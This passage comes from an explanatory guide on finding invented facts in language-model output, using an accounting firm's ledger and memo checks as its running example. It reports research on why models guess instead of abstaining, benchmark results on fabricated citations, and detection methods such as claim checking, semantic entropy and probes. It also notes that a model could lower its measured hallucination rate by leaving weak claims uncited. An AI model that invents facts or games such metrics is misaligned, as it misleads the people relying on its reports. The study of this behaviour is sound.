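For a small file, the calculation has to account for the fact that no row is checked twice. An error rate of 0.5% in the firm's 400-row ledger means two wrong rows. A sample of 100 misses both about 56% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding at least one requires 311 rows, so the bookkeeper might as well read all 400.

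The rows checked should come from all over the file, because a model can damage one part and leave the rest intact. Suppose a 4,000-row file contains 20 consecutive wrong rows. A random sample of 100 rows will miss all of them about 60% of the time, compared with about 97% for 100 consecutive rows from a random starting point.

If the sample contains no errors, the same formula gives an upper limit for the error rate. After checking 100 rows from a large file and finding no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the file's rows are wrong. After 598, it can be equally confident that fewer than 0.5% are wrong, though a file of 10,000 rows could still contain almost 50 errors. Finding one error is a good reason to stop sampling and look for its cause, because a script may then be able to find every other row with the same fault.

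## Detecting invented facts

A ledger row can be checked against the bank statement, but there may be nothing to check an invented fact against. If the model writes that the £12.60 missing from the payment for invoice 2214 is a standard fee from the bank's price list, the sentence reads the same whether the model found the fee in the list, recalled it or made it up.

### Why models guess

The best-known explanation for invented facts is that training and testing both reward guessing. It first appeared in September 2025 in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The latest version is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). Most of the team worked at OpenAI.

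Their argument begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. The finished model gives every possible statement a probability, so it can also serve as a crude judge of truth: count a statement as valid if its probability is above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing is tied to its error rate as a judge:

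$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid?") is its error rate as a judge on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. $\mathcal{V}$ and $\mathcal{E}$ are the sets of valid and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their real frequency. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

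If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model can only spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. When used to judge whether a given date is correct, it is then wrong half the time. There are 364 false dates for one true one, so the formula gives an error rate of at least $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. Picking a date at random gives the same rate.

A pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many things have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Capitals of countries appear many times in training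 data, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theory explains invented references less well. Books and articles usually appear in many places, yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database. That may be true, but the theory then allows models either to invent references or to get them right, so it doesn't predict much about citations.

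The theorem also doesn't establish anything definite about a finished assistant. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", though the model becomes less well calibrated. The proposed explanation for why this hasn't worked better involves scoring.

### The expected score of a guess

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs $L$. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns on average

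$$p - (1-p)L$$

With ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, $L$ is 0 and the guess earns $p$. That is never less than the 0 points for abstaining, so a model that wants the highest score should always answer. With a penalty, it should answer only if

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Chance of being right | No penalty | $L = 1$ ($t$ = 50%) | $L = 3$ ($t$ = 75%) | $L = 9$ ($t$ = 90%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
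| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets over three quarters of its answers wrong but has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

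They then tested whether scoring discourages a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1:

| Model | Correct, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Correct, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
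| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Every model made fewer errors and every model lost accuracy, so a company that competes on accuracy has a reason to leave the check out. Their remedy is an "open rubric", which states in the question itself how much an error costs. With open rubrics the check raised every model's score at every penalty. (At zero penalty it was a different check, though, because the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.)

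Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. So the accounting firm should probably tell the model that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But it shouldn't rely on this alone, because at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering.

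### How far the incentive explanation goes

The experiment shows which scoring rules favour a safeguard, but it doesn't show that developers would adopt it if the rules changed. Benchmarks also aren't the only thing that rewards confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, that reward models trained on their ratings learn this preference, and that language models used as judges make it worse. If these preferences cause much of the problem, penalties on leaderboards would leave that part unsolved.

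OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The more pessimistic argument that no model can avoid them relies on a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can match a computable "ground truth" function on every input, as described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). The proof is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because a model that refuses every question states nothing false but still doesn't match the function. False statements are what matter to someone deciding whether to trust a memo, and a model can in principle avoid them.

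Some leaderboards have started to reward models for avoiding hallucination. Raschka writes in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' headline index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a set of factual questions and 5% to avoiding hallucination on them. The 5% weight is enough that a model that gets half of the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest would gain from guessing only if the guess had about a two-thirds chance of being correct.

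### Invented claims with citations

In most real work, a model writes several paragraphs and cites sources, unlike when it answers short factual questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of longer, cited writing with 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three exchanges. Every message to the tested model included an instruction to support its factual claims with citations in the text.

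In the first three subjects, the software drew 100 of the opening questions, sampled up to five claims from each reply and checked them against the web. In programming, it checked whole replies for packages, functions or installation commands that don't exist. These are the shares that failed, in percent:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
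| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Web search helped a great deal on average, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions, as did Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. All the models in the study date from 2025, and newer models in a family generally did better than older ones (GPT-5.2 without reasoning averaged 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5).

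A claim can fail because its source doesn't exist as cited, or because the source is real but doesn't support what the model attributes to it. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but it requires answers that don't change over time.

The judge's instructions fail a claim's content automatically whenever its reference fails. Subtracting one rate from the other therefore gives the share of claims with a real source that doesn't support them. For the research questions:

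| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Real source, unsupported claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28.1% | 45.7% |
| with web search | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| with web search | 7.0% | 22.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It didn't change the share of misused sources for GPT-5.2, so a reader who only checked that each source exists would have found about one in eight of that model's failures. Fan and colleagues think part of the problem is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

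The judge was strict, which inflates both columns. It rejected a reference if any detail was wrong, in one case because an article ended on page 645, not 644. It also failed a claim if the source supported only part of it. A lawyer would want to know about either fault, but most people wouldn't call either one an invented source.

### Do errors spread through the conversation?

Failure rates rose with each exchange on legal, research and medical questions. They fell in programming, apparently because the conversations began with a broad request ("build X") and narrowed to fixing one function, which left fewer opportunities to invent facts.

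Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to the models' own earlier mistakes, as in the adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues. They cite as evidence that some wrong references from the first reply reappear later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 wrong references (20%), GPT-5.2 with reasoning 19 of 152 (13%), and Claude Opus 4.5 10 of 256 (4%).

This seems like weak support for the general explanation. A model may get a paper's details wrong twice for the same reason, without copying its earlier answer. The follow-up questions may also have been more detailed than the opening ones and so harder to answer. Editing the history, as in the adding experiment, would separate these possibilities. A tester would correct the wrong references in the first reply, send the same follow-up question, and check whether the later failure rate drops.

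### Obscure subjects and imaginary ones

A common quick test is to ask a model about something that doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues compared this with asking about real but obscure things. They wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each category. Some were about imaginary papers and artworks, and others were about papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. Both kinds of question had the same wording.

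Models abstained more often on the imaginary items and invented more answers about the obscure ones, probably because the training data contains no trace of an imaginary paper but just enough about an obscure one to prompt a guess. So even if a model correctly tells the accounting firm that an imaginary bank doesn't exist, it may still invent the fees of a small real one. The firm could test for this better with, say, 50 real but little-known price lists that it has on file, plus a few imaginary ones for comparison.

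Reasoning affected abstention differently in different families. GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning than without it, and the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

### Why hallucination benchmarks disagree

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. It gives each model three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. The hallucination rate is

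$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version from October 2026, has a different leader on each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

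If the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, these figures determine the rest, apart from rounding:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partial or not attempted | 37% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not fully correct | 11% | 69% |

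About three in four of Fable 5.1's complete answers are right, though a reader who saw its "hallucination rate" of 69% might conclude that most of what it writes is false. By the formula for a guess, Fable 5.1 is better than Carbon if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a correct answer, and worse if it is more.

A model can also get a low rate by saying very little. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. Argon's 4% doesn't mean it knows the most either. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

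HalluHard measures the share of claims that fail, counting only those its software could extract and verify. For programming, it instead measures the share of replies that contain at least one invented function. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a reply with several claims has more chances to fail than a single claim does. If each of five claims in a reply has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 23% of such replies contain an error. The published averages of 30.2% and 38.2% combine both kinds of rate. On just the three subjects with citations, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search fails on 30.6% of claims and GPT-5.2 on 45.7%.

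*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from the company Vectara, instead tests whether a model's summaries and answers stick to documents it has been given. A model that does this perfectly can still invent facts when it has no document, and it can repeat errors from a document that is wrong. Vectara's kind of test is the most relevant to the ledger job, where the model should use only the files. HalluHard and AA-Omniscience are more relevant to the fee on the bank's price list.

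Even within one benchmark, scores from different versions aren't comparable. In version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell even though the models hadn't changed. The questions do not seem to have leaked, because scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

### Checking claims against sources

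The most direct way to find an invented fact is to look it up. HalluHard's judge does this in four steps:

1. *Extract the claims.* A model splits the answer into single statements, each with its citation.
2. *Search for evidence.* Another model writes search queries, reads the results and decides whether it needs more, for at most five rounds.
3. *Open the full source.* The software downloads web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
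4. *Compare.* The judge decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the statement. If it can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

The third step is what distinguishes it from an older tool, SAFE, which reads only the short extracts that a search engine returns. To compare the tools, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking over 120 claims from ten answers. These are the rates of agreement:

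| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI's web search with the people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

With about 120 claims, the 95% interval for 87.9% is roughly 81% to 93%, so the ranking of the three tools isn't certain. But in half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text to judge the claim, which is a good reason to open the source.

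An error rate of 12% is large enough to affect the published results. If the judge wrongly fails 12% of sound claims and wrongly passes 12% of unsound ones, a measured rate of 29.6% corresponds to a true rate of about 23%. The two error rates may differ, though. In one legal example, the judge rejected a genuine court decision because the search hadn't returned enough to confirm the page numbers. In another, it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited decision never states.

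HalluHard extracts only claims that have a citation, so a model could lower its measured hallucination rate by leaving its weakest claims uncited. A firm that adapts the procedure should also extract uncited claims.

### Asking the same question several times

If a model doesn't know a fact, it may give a different answer each time someone asks for it. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes this as confabulation, in which answers are arbitrary or contradict one another when someone repeats the question.

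Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The tester asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "£12.60" and "twelve pounds sixty" count as the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

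where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. (Another version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them.)

Suppose the firm asks ten times what the bank charges for a foreign payment. Six answers are £12.60, three are £15 and one is £10:

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give $\ln 10$, about 2.30. There is no universal threshold for concern, so the firm has to choose one by trying the method on questions whose answers it knows.

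The entropy measures only how much the answers disagree, so if all ten answers are £12.60 and the real fee is £9, the entropy is still zero. The SimpleQA experiment gives some idea of how common such repeated errors are, since its two-answer check is a small version of the same method. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check, as did about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined a third of the questions, so its remaining errors may have been its more confident ones. The check also rejected between 8% and 27% of each model's correct answers.

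More than two answers would be better, because two can agree by chance. With the shares in the example, two random answers would agree 46% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2$), and the question would appear settled. Ten answers would nearly always reveal the disagreement.

A long memo is harder to test this way because ten versions of it will differ in many harmless respects. The tester has to turn each claim into a question with a single right answer, such as "What does the bank charge for a foreign payment?", and sample answers to it in a fresh session. If the memo were still in the context, the model could copy its answer from there. A question like "Name a reason why a payment might arrive short" would score high even if every reply were correct, because correct replies can differ.

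### Reading the model's internal signals

A model may also have some information about its own uncertainty that its words don't show. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites earlier work in which larger models were reasonably good at estimating whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were right. A customer can ask a model how sure it is, but the negative scores on SimpleQA suggest that the reply may be unreliable.

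Researchers with access to a model's weights can look at the numbers inside it as it writes. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers, $h$, at each token and calculates the probability that the token belongs to an invented item:

$$P(\text{invented}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from examples that someone has labelled. The model itself doesn't change.

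Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built such probes for long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They focused on names, dates, citations and similar items, because each corresponds to specific words in the text, and used web search to label which ones were invented. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, their classifiers reached an AUC of 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen invented item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Labelling the text is expensive, but labelled answers from one model also helped to train classifiers for others.

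A probe with an AUC of 0.90 can still raise many false alarms when invented items are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 names and dates are invented, and at the chosen threshold the probe catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. It will then flag 40 invented items and about 143 genuine ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags will be right. The probe is accurate enough for deciding what a person should check first, but not for deleting items automatically.

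Probes learn from labeled text, so they may do worse on kinds of error that the text didn't contain. For example, a probe trained on names and dates may not catch a citation to a real source that doesn't support the claim. There is also no reason to expect a clear signal of doubt when a model has learned a falsehood from many sources.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Errors it misses | Likely false alarms |
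| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim checking | The answer and the sources | Searching and reading for every claim | Claims it didn't extract, and false statements in the sources themselves | True claims whose evidence the search didn't find, and fair paraphrases |
| Repeated sampling | Permission to ask the model again | Several extra answers per claim, and grouping them | Errors that the model repeats every time | Questions with more than one right answer |
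| Internal probes | The model's weights, and labelled text | Little per answer, but a lot to set up | Kinds of error absent from the labels | Genuine items that resemble invented ones to the probe |

The accounting firm rents its model from a company, so it can't use a probe unless the company provides one. Repeated sampling is useful when no source is available or when deciding which claims to look up first. Only claim checking compares the answer with anything outside the model, and it needn't be expensive. The searches for ten HalluHard answers cost about $0.11, plus the fee for a small judge model. Most of the firm's expense will be paying people to work on disputed cases.

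### An order for checking a long answer

Suppose the model writes a five-page memo for a client on why several payments arrived short. Someone at the firm could check it in this order:

1. *Mark every name, number, quotation and citation.* These are specific enough to be plainly right or wrong, and an invented one often undermines the sentences around it. Begin with those that the conclusion depends on.
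2. *Search the firm's own files.* A script can confirm that invoice 2214 exists and that £12.60 appears next to it. It can also look for each quotation word for word. A quotation from a supplied file that doesn't appear there is altered or invented.
3. *Look up each citation.* The title, author, date and section should all belong to the same document.
4. *Open the source and find the passage.* Check every part of the claim separately. The price list may contain a £12.60 fee that applies to outgoing payments only.
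5. *Recalculate the totals and percentages* from figures that have already passed.
6. *Turn to the important claims without a source.* Look for one. If there is none, ask the question again in several fresh sessions, and treat disagreement as a reason to remove the claim. Agreement isn't confirmation.

Claims about what the model itself did, such as having consulted the correspondence, belong with the tool log and not with this list.

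The third step is quick, but it isn't enough on its own. If the memo had 15 citations and they failed as often as those from GPT-5.2 with web search did on research questions, that step would find about one bad reference. Another seven claims would cite a real source that doesn't support them, and finding those would require opening the sources.
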